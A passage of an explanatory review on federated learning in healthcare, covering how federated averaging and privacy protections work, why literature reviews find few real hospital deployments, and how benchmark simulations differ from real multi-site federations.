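# Federated learning in healthcare: many benchmark studies, few deployments, and the governance barriers

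## How federated learning works and what counts as deployment

Federated learning trains one machine learning model at several institutions, usually hospitals, while each keeps its own patient records. The sites exchange the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Researchers have published hundreds of healthcare studies on the method, but only a few dozen connected real hospitals. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 studies and classed 25 as real deployments. Even fewer studies have led to a model that staff use in routine patient care.

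### Why hospitals train together and seldom pool their records

Most hospitals have too few examples of important cases to train software on. In radiotherapy for children with tumours in the upper abdomen, for instance, planners must outline the healthy organs near the tumour so that the beam spares them. Software could draw the outlines, but the examples it needs to learn from are scarce. For this reason, centres in Utrecht and Heidelberg trained a shared outlining model, described in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026). Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large while their records are scattered over many health systems.

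A model trained on one hospital's data often does badly at another, where the scanners, patients and record-keeping differ. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2023), a review of 89 papers on new federated methods, notes that each hospital may serve a fundamentally different patient population, and that differences in clinical practice lead to missing values and mismatched variable names. Besides providing more data, training across several hospitals exposes the model to more of this variety before it is used at a new site.

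Pooled training, the obvious remedy, means copying all the data into one database and training there. *The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) explains why this seldom happens. Regulation restricts the use of health data, and removing names and birth dates often fails to hide patients' identities; researchers have reconstructed a patient's face from CT and MRI scans. Good datasets are also expensive to build, so their owners may see commercial value in them and prefer not to give them away. Once copies are shared, nobody can realistically recall them.

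These obstacles affect how to read accuracy comparisons in the field. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), who built a platform that links sites in the UK and Thailand, argue in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* that pooling data is often not lawful or contractually available. Researchers usually compare federated learning with pooled training, but for a hospital that cannot pool, the alternative is local training, in which a model learns from that hospital's data alone.

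Rieke and colleagues made an early case for federated learning in health. The seventeen authors, from universities, hospitals and companies including NVIDIA, wrote that each institution would set its own rules for its data and be able to grant and withdraw access. Hospitals could study rare diseases together, large image archives would not need copying, and patients in remote areas could benefit from the same quality of machine-aided diagnosis as patients at busy centres. The paper sets out expectations, supported by a handful of early studies and projects then under way. It also acknowledges that federated learning does not repair poor data, and that developers who cannot see the records cannot examine an individual failure to find out why the model got it wrong.

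### One training round

A federation usually has a coordinator, the party that runs a central server, and a number of sites. The server holds the global model, which is the version all the sites share. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current global model to every site.
2. Each site trains that model on its own records, inside its own computer system, for an agreed number of passes through the data.
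3. Each site sends back a model update, meaning its changed parameters, along with the number of records it used.
4. The server averages the updates into a new global model.

The cycle repeats until the model stops improving or the agreed number of rounds is complete. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the server must receive every update before the next round can begin, so the slowest site determines how long each round takes. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* cites a melanoma pathology project whose experiments took several days because the image files were large and the sites' computers were unequal.

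The usual averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If site $k$ trained on $n_k$ records and ended with parameters $W_k$, the new global model is

$$W_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,W_k, \qquad n = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K .$$

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, and after local training their values for one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Weighting by patients gives

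$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.2 + 3{,}000 \times 0.4 + 6{,}000 \times 0.5}{10{,}000} = 0.44 .$$

Weighting the hospitals equally gives $(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.37$. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter, and a modern model has millions.

The gap between 0.44 and 0.37 comes entirely from the choice of weights. Under patient weighting the largest hospital supplies 60 per cent of the result and the smallest 10 per cent. Under equal weighting, one patient at the smallest hospital has six times the influence of one patient at the largest. Neither choice is neutral. Rieke and colleagues write the general aim of federated learning as making a weighted sum of the sites' errors as small as possible,

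$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{L}_k(X_k;\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_k$ for the error on site $k$'s private data $X_k$, and $w_k$ for a positive weight that the formula leaves open. Somebody has to fill it in, and in doing so decides whose errors matter most. Small technical choices can do this unnoticed. The example algorithm in the same paper weights each site by the number of training steps it ran, which matches patient weighting only if every site makes the same number of passes through its data in batches of the same size. If the smallest hospital in the example made six passes and the others one, and the local values stayed as they were, the average would fall to 0.36.

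A second weakness of averaging is that local models drift towards their own patients between rounds. If each site took a single training step on all its data before reporting back, the patient-weighted average would equal one step of pooled training, but sites take many steps between rounds to save communication. Rieke and colleagues warn that more local training weakens the guarantee that the procedure minimises the shared error, and that FedAvg is prone to fail when data differ between sites. Variants such as FedProx try to limit the drift by penalising a local model for moving far from the global one. Even a successful average may suit some hospitals poorly. The smallest hospital in the example arrived at 0.2 and gets back 0.44. If its patients really are different, local training might have served them better, which is why Rieke and colleagues advise participants to agree before training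 on what "best" will mean.

Firewalls can complicate the exchange of models between sites, though this step is simple in principle. In Heidelberg and Utrecht, they prevented the two centres from communicating directly. In every round, the Heidelberg machine uploaded its parameters to a cloud storage service, and a stand-in program inside the Utrecht network collected them and passed them to the server. The new global model returned by the same route.

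A federation can also run without a central server. In peer-to-peer designs, the sites exchange parameters directly. In Swarm Learning, one such design, the sites elect a new leader each round to do the averaging. Garcia-Dias and colleagues chose a central hub for their own platform because it gave them one place to record each site's approval, and they accepted that it would be a single point of failure. Patient records stay at the sites in both designs.

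### A few hospitals, or millions of phones

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced FedAvg in 2017 to learn from data on mobile phones. The large working systems are still of this kind, which specialists call cross-device federated learning. They call learning among a few institutions cross-silo. A phone system draws hundreds or thousands of devices for each round from a very large pool, and it hardly matters if some drop out. According to Kuo and colleagues, technology companies with sole access to a large network of users run such systems. A company in that position can decide on its own to start one.

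In a hospital federation, any site can refuse to take part. Losing one site of five may remove the only source of data on a certain kind of patient, and each site has its own security rules, budget and lawyers. Rieke and colleagues expected hospitals to have relatively powerful computers and reliable networks, so that they could train larger models with more local steps than phones can. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* cautions that hospitals tend not to have high-performance computing. Both can be true, since a hospital's computer is powerful compared with a phone but often weak compared with a research laboratory's. Hardware was unequal even between the two specialist centres in the radiotherapy project, where one ran a 96-core machine and the other a 16-core machine with an older graphics processor.

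### What model updates can reveal

Keeping records local avoids the largest privacy risk, which is copying individual records into a central database. It also limits the damage from a large breach, as the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) notes in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning*. But model parameters retain traces of their training data, and whatever the parameters' legal status, a determined recipient can sometimes use them to recover information about that data.

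A simple example shows how model updates can reveal patient data. Suppose a site trains a model that predicts an outcome $y$ as $\hat{y} = w_1 \times \text{age} + w_2 \times \text{blood pressure} + b$. The site computes the gradient for one patient, which gives the size and direction of the correction to each parameter, and sends it to the server. With squared error, the gradient is $2(\hat{y}-y) \times \text{age}$ for $w_1$, $2(\hat{y}-y) \times \text{blood pressure}$ for $w_2$, and $2(\hat{y}-y)$ for $b$. A server that receives 35, 70 and 0.5 can divide the first two values by the third to learn that the patient is 70 years old with a blood pressure of 140. Real updates combine many patients and many training steps, which makes this reconstruction much harder but not impossible. A model can also memorise unusual patient records.

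*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), advises organisations to assess the risk that an attacker sees the gradients, watches the model change over time, isolates a single site's update, or manipulates the model. The Spanish agency describes another risk, membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In medicine, membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, for example if a hospital trained only on patients with HIV.

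Three techniques reduce these risks:

- Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that the result would be almost equally probable if any one record were missing.
- Secure aggregation has the sites disguise their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so that the server learns only the total.
- Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates while they are still encrypted, so that only the holder of the key can read the total.

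The formal version of differential privacy says that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection and more noise, and the noise can cost accuracy.

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's values from the server. The three hospitals above have weighted values of 200, 1,200 and 3,000. They agree on masks of +700, −500 and −200, which add up to zero, and send 900, 700 and 2,800. The server adds these to get 4,400 and divides by 10,000 patients to get 0.44, without seeing any hospital's true value. Homomorphic encryption also hides the individual values, but by a different method. Neither method stops the finished model from revealing training data it has memorised, which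 is the risk differential privacy addresses. They also give little protection in very small federations. If two hospitals train together, each can subtract its own contribution from the total and recover the other's.

How much of this a project needs depends partly on who is in it. Rieke and colleagues distinguish federations whose members are bound by an enforceable agreement, where deliberate attacks are less of a worry, from larger ones where such an agreement is impractical. Reaching an agreement also takes work. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) draws on a three-year project among nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries, whose members spent months on a common model and a code of conduct. The paper concludes that technical privacy measures cannot replace that work.

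### Four stages and one overloaded word

Several quite different achievements go by the name of federated learning "in healthcare". Four stages cover them.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated federation | Researchers split a dataset into artificial sites, usually on one machine | Whether the training method copes with divided data |
| Real federation | Separate institutions train or test a model on private data, inside their own computer systems | Whether the institutions can connect, agree and finish a run, and how accurate the model is on their stored records |
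| Evaluation in clinical practice | A study team runs the finished model on current patients under a study protocol | Whether the model works on live data, and whether it changes decisions or outcomes |
| Routine clinical use | The model's output reaches staff and informs the care of current patients, outside any study | Whether the hospital can rely on the model and maintain it |

*Hybrid one-shot and vertical federated learning framework for privacy-preserving brain tumor classification* describes a typical simulated federation, in which the researchers split a single set of brain images into five parts and treated each part as a hospital. They state that the work is not evidence of clinical readiness. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025), which reports on a competition between averaging methods, lists what such simulations leave out: dropped connections,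 unequal hardware, security protocols and the labour of coordinating institutions. It also gives the case for simulation, which lets researchers compare many methods cheaply under identical conditions before asking a hospital to open a port in its firewall. That is a good reason to start with simulation, but the results don't show how a method would handle the problems left out.

Real federation includes federated training and federated evaluation. In federated training, the sites help train the model. In federated evaluation, the coordinator sends a finished model to the sites, and each site tests it on its own data and returns only scores. The sites cannot influence the model through this exchange. Hospitals may find federated evaluation easier to approve than federated training. It still uses stored records, so it counts as real federation, not evaluation in clinical practice.

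Some projects are hard to classify. Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran training and evaluation across nodes in the UK and Thailand, but on synthetic chest X-rays, so they tested the connections and approvals of a real federation without using private patient data. They also warn that the literature confuses the number of hospitals where a platform is installed with the number that have trained a model on it. RACOON, a German radiology network, has its platform at all 38 of the country's university hospitals, but its published federated training ran at six. CODA, a network in Québec, covers eight hospitals and 1.09 million patients, but its federated learning demonstration was a simulation on a dataset from outside the network. The brain tumour federation FeTS is the clear exception, since 71 sites trained on 6,314 cases.

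Calling a system "deployed" obscures most of these differences. To an engineer, a system is deployed once it runs in the environment it was built for. Kuo and colleagues use the word in that sense, for setting up the federated system and running it at remote sites. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, which reports on a German project that trained over the internet on clinical infrastructure, also uses it this way, including for earlier multi-hospital training runs. These are all real federations, but a hospital manager who reads "deployed in 38 hospitals" is likely to picture doctors looking at the model's output.

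The ambiguity about what counts as deployment also affects the statistics. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, puts "real world clinical deployment" at 13 per cent of its studies, about four times the share that Pitsik and colleagues found. The two reviews covered different papers, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference, but a reader cannot tell how much without knowing which stage each review counted as deployment. Reaching one stage also does not guarantee reaching the next. A real federation can produce a model that no ward ever uses, and a model in routine clinical use no longer needs the federation that trained it.

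## Literature reviews that count deployments

Reviewers who have counted real federations in healthcare agree that there are few. The shares they report range from 3 to 41 per cent, mainly because they searched in different places and defined "real" differently.

### The counts

*Federated machine learning in healthcare* (2024), by Teo and colleagues, is the broadest of these reviews. They screened 22,693 articles published up to 31 August 2023, kept 612, and classed 5.2 per cent of those, about 32 studies, as real-life applications. Most of the others were proofs of concept or simulations.

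Pitsik and colleagues searched only PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers, for papers from 2016 onward. They found 1,338 papers, kept 772 and called 25 of those (3.2 per cent) genuine real-world deployments. Their abstract does not define "genuine". They kept more than half of the papers they found, while Teo and colleagues kept one in 37.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, searched nine databases for work up to May 2024. They kept 107 of the 1,149 papers they started with, including some on general methods that used health data only in their experiments. They classed ten of the 107 (9.3 per cent) as deployments in real clinical networks and the other 97 as prototypes or simulations. The ten are a loose group. The examples they list are the papers they cite for Flare and Fed-BioMed, two software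 packages for running federations, and the paper on CODA, the Québec network whose federated learning demonstration was a simulation.

Two specialist reviews are smaller. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* covers 68 studies from January 2019 to August 2026, selected from 6,361 records. In six of them (8.8 per cent), separate institutions trained the model. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a June 2026 review, covers 22 studies, nine of which (40.9 per cent) used what the review calls real multi-site data.

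Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data*, excluded simulations, so their review cannot show what share of federated learning studies are deployments. They ran their searches on 29 October 2020, screened 2,171 records, read 99 papers in full and kept 13. Studies had to have geographically separate sites and report something about clinical outcomes or applicability. Even among the 13, the study with the most sites, which covered 28,000 intensive care patients from 50 American hospitals, used publicly available records. Anyone can copy such records onto one machine, so this may not have been a real federation.

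| Review | Literature | Included | Called real | Test for "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | To August 2023 | 612 | About 32 (5.2%) | Real-life application |
| Pitsik and colleagues | PubMed, from 2016 | 772 | 25 (3.2%) | Genuine real-world deployment |
| Li and colleagues | Nine databases, to May 2024 | 107 | 10 (9.3%) | Deployment in distributed clinical settings |
| *Federated learning in cancer imaging* | Four databases, 2019 to August 2026 | 68 | 6 (8.8%) | Training across real, distributed sites |
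| *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* | Cardiovascular studies | 22 | 9 (40.9%) | Real multi-site data |
| Crowson and colleagues | Five databases, to October 2020 | 13 | 13 (no share) | Geographically separate sites |

The cardiovascular figure shows how much the shares depend on the last column. Data from several hospitals can still be stored on one researcher's computer. The cancer imaging review included 32 further studies that were simulations of this kind, with each artificial site holding one real hospital's data. Counting them as real would raise that review's share from 8.8 per cent to as much as 56 per cent. Li and colleagues found 37 studies that kept the natural divisions in their data, and counting those as real would raise their share from 9 to about 35 per cent.

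Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, want authors to settle the question themselves by declaring a level from 0 to 5 in every abstract. They took the idea from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- Level 0 is training at a single institution.
- At level 1, researchers split one dataset into artificial sites.
- At level 2, they gather data from several real sites and then simulate a federation among them.
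- Level 3 begins when institutions keep their own data and train across their firewalls, with a good deal of manual work.
- Level 4 adds standard data formats and some automation.
- At level 5, training runs continuously inside live clinical systems.

Applying the line between levels 2 and 3 would remove most of the disagreement between the cancer and cardiovascular reviews. But the scale grades how training happens, not whether doctors use the models. A hospital could rely every day on a finished model from a level 3 project, while staff elsewhere could ignore the output of a level 5 system that had updated itself for years.

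### What the reviewers found wrong with the studies

Li and colleagues went beyond counting and judged that the vast majority of the methods they read were unfit for clinical use. They name these flaws, among others:

- Most researchers pooled their data and then split it artificially, often varying only the amount of data at each site. Real hospitals also differ in their mix of diagnoses and in how they take measurements.
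- Only 12 of the 107 studies described how they brought data into a common format. Only two checked data quality, one of them by removing impossible values such as negative heart rates.
- Some 84 per cent did not explain how each site divided its data between training and testing.
- Only 15 tested the model on data from a source it had not met in training.
- No study dealt with unequal hardware or networks, and only two considered data that change over time.
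- Only 41 protected the model updates. Sites often sent other information, such as their number of patients, with no protection at all.
- Researchers released their code in 29 studies, and in only one of those did they also release the trained model.

Some of these flaws follow from simulation itself. A study that runs on one machine doesn't have to deal with unequal hardware, and a dataset that someone has already cleaned and pooled doesn't need to be put into a common format. Treating these flaws as a separate reason why the models never reached hospitals would count the same problem twice. But poor testing on outside data would hold back any medical model, however its developers trained it.

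Studies that train across real institutions can also have weak methods. Crowson and colleagues used a standard checklist for prediction models and rated six of the 13 multi-institution studies they reviewed at high risk of bias. Only one of the 13 examined possible bias in its own data, and only one used a common data model, a shared format that lets the same query run at every site. They suspect that federation makes some problems harder to find because each team sees only its own patients. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* also concluded that systemic problems compromised many of the methods it reviewed.

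Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning*. They reviewed 25 journal papers and found that federated models beat pooled ones in 15 of them, which they take as evidence that the method works in clinical settings. But 18 of the 25 papers used at least one public dataset, and four used only private data. Although they set out to assess real-world implementation, they do not count how many of the papers trained models across separate institutions. Only five papers named the rule for combining updates, and only five described their privacy method, so a hospital would often lack the details it needed to repeat the work.

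### Growth by year

Two of the reviews allow a count by year of publication, one for three cancers and one for studies across separate institutions.

| Year | Multi-institution studies in Crowson and colleagues | Breast, lung and prostate cancer studies in Ankolekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | not covered |
| 2017 | 2 | not covered |
| 2018 | 0 | not covered |
| 2019 | 2 | not covered |
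| 2020 | 8 (to 29 October) | 0 |
| 2021 | not covered | 4 |
| 2022 | not covered | 8 |
| 2023 | not covered | 13 (to 1 September) |

Both columns rise steeply. The 13 cancer papers of 2023 appeared in eight months, a pace of about 20 a year.

The zero for 2020 is doubtful, though. A study of 23,203 lung cancer patients at eight sites in five countries was published that year, and Crowson and colleagues include it. Ankolekar and colleagues probably missed it because they required the phrase "federated learning" and its title uses "distributed learning". Only three of the 13 titles in the earlier review contain the word "federated". Hospitals were training models together before the term became common, so part of the growth in these counts reflects wider use of the term. Searches that depend on it also miss some of the oldest real federations, which lowers the share of real federations they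 find.

Neither column shows whether the number of real federations has grown since 2020. That would require yearly counts based on one definition, which none of the reviews in the table of counts provides.

### Why 5.2 and 3.2 per cent do not make a trend

In the two largest reviews, Teo and colleagues found about 32 real applications by August 2023, or 5.2 per cent of the studies they reviewed, and Pitsik and colleagues, writing almost three years later in 2026, found 25, or 3.2 per cent. Published studies do not disappear, so the drop must come from the search or the definition, and it does not show that real deployment is becoming rarer.

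The lower share in Pitsik and colleagues' review probably reflects, in part, a stricter test for "real". Their PubMed search could also have contributed, since it covered only part of what Teo and colleagues screened. But a medical index ought to contain relatively more hospital projects and fewer computer science papers, which would raise the share. The difference is small, and the two shares would match if Pitsik and colleagues had classed 15 more of their 772 studies as real.

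The share of studies that use real federations also depends on how many simulations researchers publish. One researcher with a public dataset can write a simulation paper without involving a hospital, while a real federation needs the agreement of every site. If researchers had published half as many simulations and the same 25 real studies, the share in Pitsik and colleagues would have been 6.3 per cent instead of 3.2. The number of real federations is therefore a better measure of progress than the percentage, which mostly tracks how popular simulation is.

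Reviewers count papers, so a network that produces several can be counted more than once. Two of the 13 studies reviewed by Crowson and colleagues, from 2016 and 2017, probably describe the same network. Each trained a model on data from five sites in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands to predict the same complication of radiotherapy, and the two papers share several authors.

Literature reviews miss systems that are never described in a journal. A company that sells a federated product to hospitals, or a hospital group that trains models across its own branches, has little reason to publish. Li and colleagues write that wider deployment "remains largely undocumented". They could not find out from the literature how individual hospitals set up their machines or what starts a new round of training. Nobody knows how many unpublished systems exist, so the true number of deployments could be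 somewhat or much higher than the reviews suggest.

The opposite error is to treat every "real" study as a working system. A team can connect six hospitals, train once on stored records, publish the accuracy and switch the connection off. Twelve of the 13 studies in Crowson and colleagues used offline learning, training on a fixed dataset rather than on records as they arrived. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* reports that most federated studies in that field are also retrospective, and calls for prospective trials to test whether accuracy holds up after deployment.

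Later writers tend to drop this distinction. Teo and colleagues wrote of "real-life" applications, but Santos and Keane, who complain about loose labels, cite the same 5.2 per cent as the share with "real clinical application" and, in a note to their reference list, "real clinical deployment". The later wording makes it sound as if 32 federated models were in use on patients, which the classification does not establish.

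### Hospital AI without federation

Few AI models of any kind reach patients, so a low number of federated learning deployments does not by itself show that federation is the obstacle. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful comparison. It reviewed 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024, while an earlier review found 494 from all the years before.

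They placed each study on a scale of technology readiness that NASA devised and others adapted for intensive care. At levels 3 and 4 researchers build a model, and at level 5 they test it on data from elsewhere. From level 6 it runs in a clinical environment, and level 9 is full integration into clinical practice. The results thin out quickly:

| Stage | Studies | Share of 1,263 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 or below: building the model | 936 | 74% |
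| Level 5: testing on outside data | 302 | 24% |
| Level 6: running live, hidden from staff | 5 | 0.4% |
| Level 7: testing whether it fits the work | 5 | 0.4% |
| Level 8: measuring its effectiveness | 15 | 1.2% |
| Level 9: integration into clinical practice | 0 | 0% |

Levels 6 to 8 together contain 25 studies, or 2 per cent. Pitsik and colleagues also counted 25, but used a different criterion. The 25 intensive care models at levels 6 to 8 ran in working hospitals, whereas training across several hospitals on stored records would not get a study past level 5 on this scale.

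A fair comparison with other models requires the number of federated models that have run on current patients. At the intensive care rate of 2 per cent, the 772 studies in Pitsik and colleagues would have produced about 15. If the true number is near 15, federated models reach hospitals about as often as other models, but if it is close to zero, federation adds a delay of its own. None of the reviews of federated learning counts these models separately, so the reviews don't show which is true.

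The reviews hint that getting access to several hospitals' data is a hurdle before deployment. Of 1,215 intensive care studies that developed a model, 447 (37 per cent) used the participating hospital's own data. Another 562 used MIMIC, a research database that outside scientists can apply to use. Developers who work inside one hospital can often get its records with that hospital's permission alone. In the reviews of federated learning that count training across sites, only 3 to 9 per cent of studies trained on several hospitals' data without moving it. The comparison is rough because data from one hospital are much easier to obtain than data from five, but federated learning was supposed to reduce that difficulty.

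Methodological weaknesses look much the same with and without federation. Using the same bias checklist, Berkhout and colleagues rated 53 per cent of 1,103 studies at high risk of bias, and Crowson and colleagues rated six of 13 federated studies (46 per cent) at high risk. Thirteen studies are too few for the difference to be meaningful.

Intensive care research also suggests that some models may go undeployed because they address problems that clinical staff did not ask for help with. A third of the studies at level 5 or below were attempts to predict which patients would die, but none of the 25 models in clinical settings did this. More than half of those 25 analysed images or video. Researchers may choose mortality because the databases record it for every patient, while staff want help with something else. The federated literature could have the same bias towards tasks with available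 data, since most of the studies in Li and colleagues were classification tasks and about half used medical images, for which there are many public datasets.

Deployment looks no more common in other fields. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* reviews 46 studies on predicting deaths around birth. All were at levels 3 to 5, and none had reached a prospective pilot. Finding none is unsurprising, since at a rate of 2 per cent one would expect only about one in 46. Both comparisons come from care of the critically ill or newborn, and a review of radiology, where hospitals buy more AI products, might give a higher figure.

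### What a count can say about causes

Pitsik and colleagues conclude that the gap between benchmark studies and deployments is mainly due to infrastructure and organisation, not algorithms. Their main evidence is that the real deployments generally performed almost as well as training on pooled data. They reason that if the method works when hospitals do connect, something else must be keeping the other hospitals from connecting.

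One weakness in the argument is that the 25 studies are only the ones that finished. Federations that broke up, whether over a contract or because the model was poor at some hospitals, probably didn't publish a paper. Good accuracy in the finished studies therefore doesn't show why the others broke up. The barriers the review names also don't all support its conclusion. Infrastructure complexity clearly does, but data that differ between sites, images that experts have only partly labelled and privacy techniques that nobody has validated are at least partly technical problems, and researchers are working on new algorithms for all of them.

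Li and colleagues had similar evidence, many simulations and a few real projects, but put more of the blame on the quality of the research. Santos and Keane agree with Pitsik and colleagues that the step from simulated to real federation is largely a matter of governance and networks, but offer no data of their own to support this. The literature counts fit both explanations. They also fit a third, that many authors wanted to publish a method and never planned to approach a hospital, in which case their simulations are not evidence of a barrier.

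The counts show that dozens of groups have trained models across separate institutions, some as early as 2016, so neither the technology nor the law makes this impossible everywhere. To learn why others have not followed, researchers have to ask the people who tried. Peltonen and Chomutare did this for their Nordic and Baltic network, where partners interpreted the rules on privacy and risk differently and specialists from different disciplines struggled to understand one another. Their account supports an organisational explanation, but it comes from a single network. A proper test would follow a group of planned federations from the first meeting onward, including those that never trained a model.

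## Benchmark experiments and multi-centre evaluation

Most evidence on the accuracy of federated models comes from benchmark experiments, in which researchers train several kinds of model on the same stored records and compare their scores. On average, federated models score slightly below models trained on pooled data and well above models trained on one hospital's data. But the hospitals in these experiments are usually simulated, and few of the studies show how well a model would perform at any particular hospital.

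### How researchers build a benchmark

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers download a public dataset, such as a collection of chest X-rays with diagnoses.
2. They set some records aside for testing and divide the rest among a number of artificial sites.
3. On one computer, a program trains a model on each site's records in turn and averages the results, as a coordinator's server would.
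4. The researchers also train a pooled model on all the records and a local model on each site's share.
5. They compare the scores of all these models on the test records.

The second step largely determines how hard the test is. If the program deals the records out at random, every site gets a similar set of patients and averaging works well. Real hospitals see different illnesses, so researchers often use a Dirichlet split, which takes its name from a probability distribution that generates random proportions. For each site, the program draws a random mix of diagnoses and fills the site with records in those proportions. In symbols,

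$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ is the mix of diagnoses in the whole dataset, $q$ is the mix at one site, and $\alpha$ controls how closely the sites resemble one another. Suppose 20 per cent of the patients in a dataset are sick. With $\alpha = 100$, about two-thirds of the sites have between 16 and 24 per cent sick patients. With $\alpha = 1$, more than a third of the sites have under 1 per cent, while a few have almost nobody else.

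An early example, *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), applied the Dirichlet split to CIFAR-10, 60,000 everyday photographs in ten classes, and tried eight values of its parameter $\alpha$. Medical researchers later adopted the method. *FedAgain* (2026), a paper on recognising kidney stones, describes it as a standard approach and treats the resulting sites as a realistic picture of how hospitals differ.

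Benchmark experiments take few resources to run and are easy to publish, since each new training method can be compared with older ones in a table. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (Mao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 methods on 22 imaging datasets covering 12 organs. *Med-MMFL* (2026) covers six methods, five datasets and three ways of splitting the data.

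Benchmarks can help researchers decide design questions, such as how much weight to give each centre. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* includes a study that used four simulated centres to diagnose an inherited thickening of the heart muscle from MRI scans. Giving each centre equal weight raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.768.

### What artificial sites leave out

A Dirichlet split changes only the mix of diagnoses at each site. A simulated site with 5 per cent pneumonia and one with 60 per cent still have X-rays taken on the same machines and labelled by the same people. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how differences between sites affect training, lists what real site boundaries preserve: very unequal site sizes, diagnoses that some sites never see, links between patients' characteristics and their illnesses, and traces of local equipment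 and working habits. It recommends keeping the real boundaries wherever a dataset records them.

Artificial sites are not always easier than real ones. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) tested a method that creates artificial sites by grouping images by similarity, as measured by a neural network. On a set of skin images, the artificial sites differed from one another more in appearance than the real sites did, but less in their mix of diagnoses. A training method could cope with one kind of difference and fail on the other.

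Benchmark studies also rely too heavily on a few public datasets. All seven studies of brain tumour outlining listed in the review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* used some version of BraTS, a public collection of brain scans, and five used nothing else. One used 50 and then 100 "institutions" with the 2018 edition, whose scans came from 13 institutions. The Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.89, which the review takes as evidence that federated learning suits large collaborations. But at least 87 of the 100 institutions were invented, so the result can't show what would happen if 100 hospitals trained together.

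Simulation also removes most of the practical work of a federation, such as getting updates through firewalls and handling gaps in hospital records. One research team controls every artificial site, so nobody has to negotiate contracts or decide who owns the model, and sites withdraw only if the researchers program them to.

Researchers who run simulations often acknowledge that they omit real-world conditions. *Hybrid one-shot and vertical federated learning framework for privacy-preserving brain tumor classification* lists separate record systems, different image archives, varying patient registration and unreliable networks among the conditions missing from its five simulated sites. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* adds organisational, legal and human factors. Because benchmarks leave these factors out, they cannot measure how much any of them holds back deployment.

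### FLamby: benchmarks with real site boundaries

In *FLamby*, Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues (2022) tried to make benchmarks more realistic by gathering seven public healthcare datasets and splitting each by where its data came from. They compared federated methods with pooled and local training.

| Data and task | What counts as a site | Sites | Records | Best federated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
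| Breast tissue slides: find tumours | Hospital | 2 | 399 | No gain over local training |
| Chest CT: outline lung nodules | Scanner manufacturer | 4 | 1,018 | No gain over local training |
| Brain MRI: outline the brain | Hospital | 3 | 566 | No gain over local training |
| Kidney CT: outline kidneys and tumours | Hospital | 6 | 96 | Between local and pooled |
| Skin images: classify lesions | Imaging system | 6 | 23,247 | Between local and pooled |
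| Breast cancer records: predict survival | Region | 6 | 1,088 | Level with pooled |
| Heart records: diagnose disease | Hospital | 4 | 740 | Level with pooled |

Federated training matched pooled training only on the two patient-record datasets, where the models were linear. It fell short on all five image datasets, and on three of those the hospitals would have gained nothing by working together. On the lung scans, several federated methods failed completely, with a Dice score of zero.

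These results are less favourable than most of the literature, and the design of the experiment may explain part of that. Cyffers and colleagues limited the number of training rounds, and they acknowledge that this may have stopped some methods from reaching their best. They also tuned the basic model settings on the pooled data and then used the same settings for federated training. This favoured the federated methods, because a real federation would have no pooled data to tune on.

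Even FLamby leaves out much of what makes hospital data difficult. It removes missing values from the heart records, and every site takes part in every round. The kidney scans originally came from 210 patients at 79 hospitals, but FLamby excludes hospitals with fewer than ten training cases to keep sites at a workable size, which leaves 96 patients at six hospitals. The 73 excluded hospitals are the kind that should benefit most from federated learning, since none of them could train a model alone.

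### Federated, pooled and local models compared

*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. They searched for studies up to March 2024 and included 160 articles, with 710 models and 8,149 comparisons. The review defines "decentralised" learning as any method that trains across several parties without moving the raw data. Of the models, 557 were federated with a central server and 111 were fully decentralised, as in Swarm Learning.

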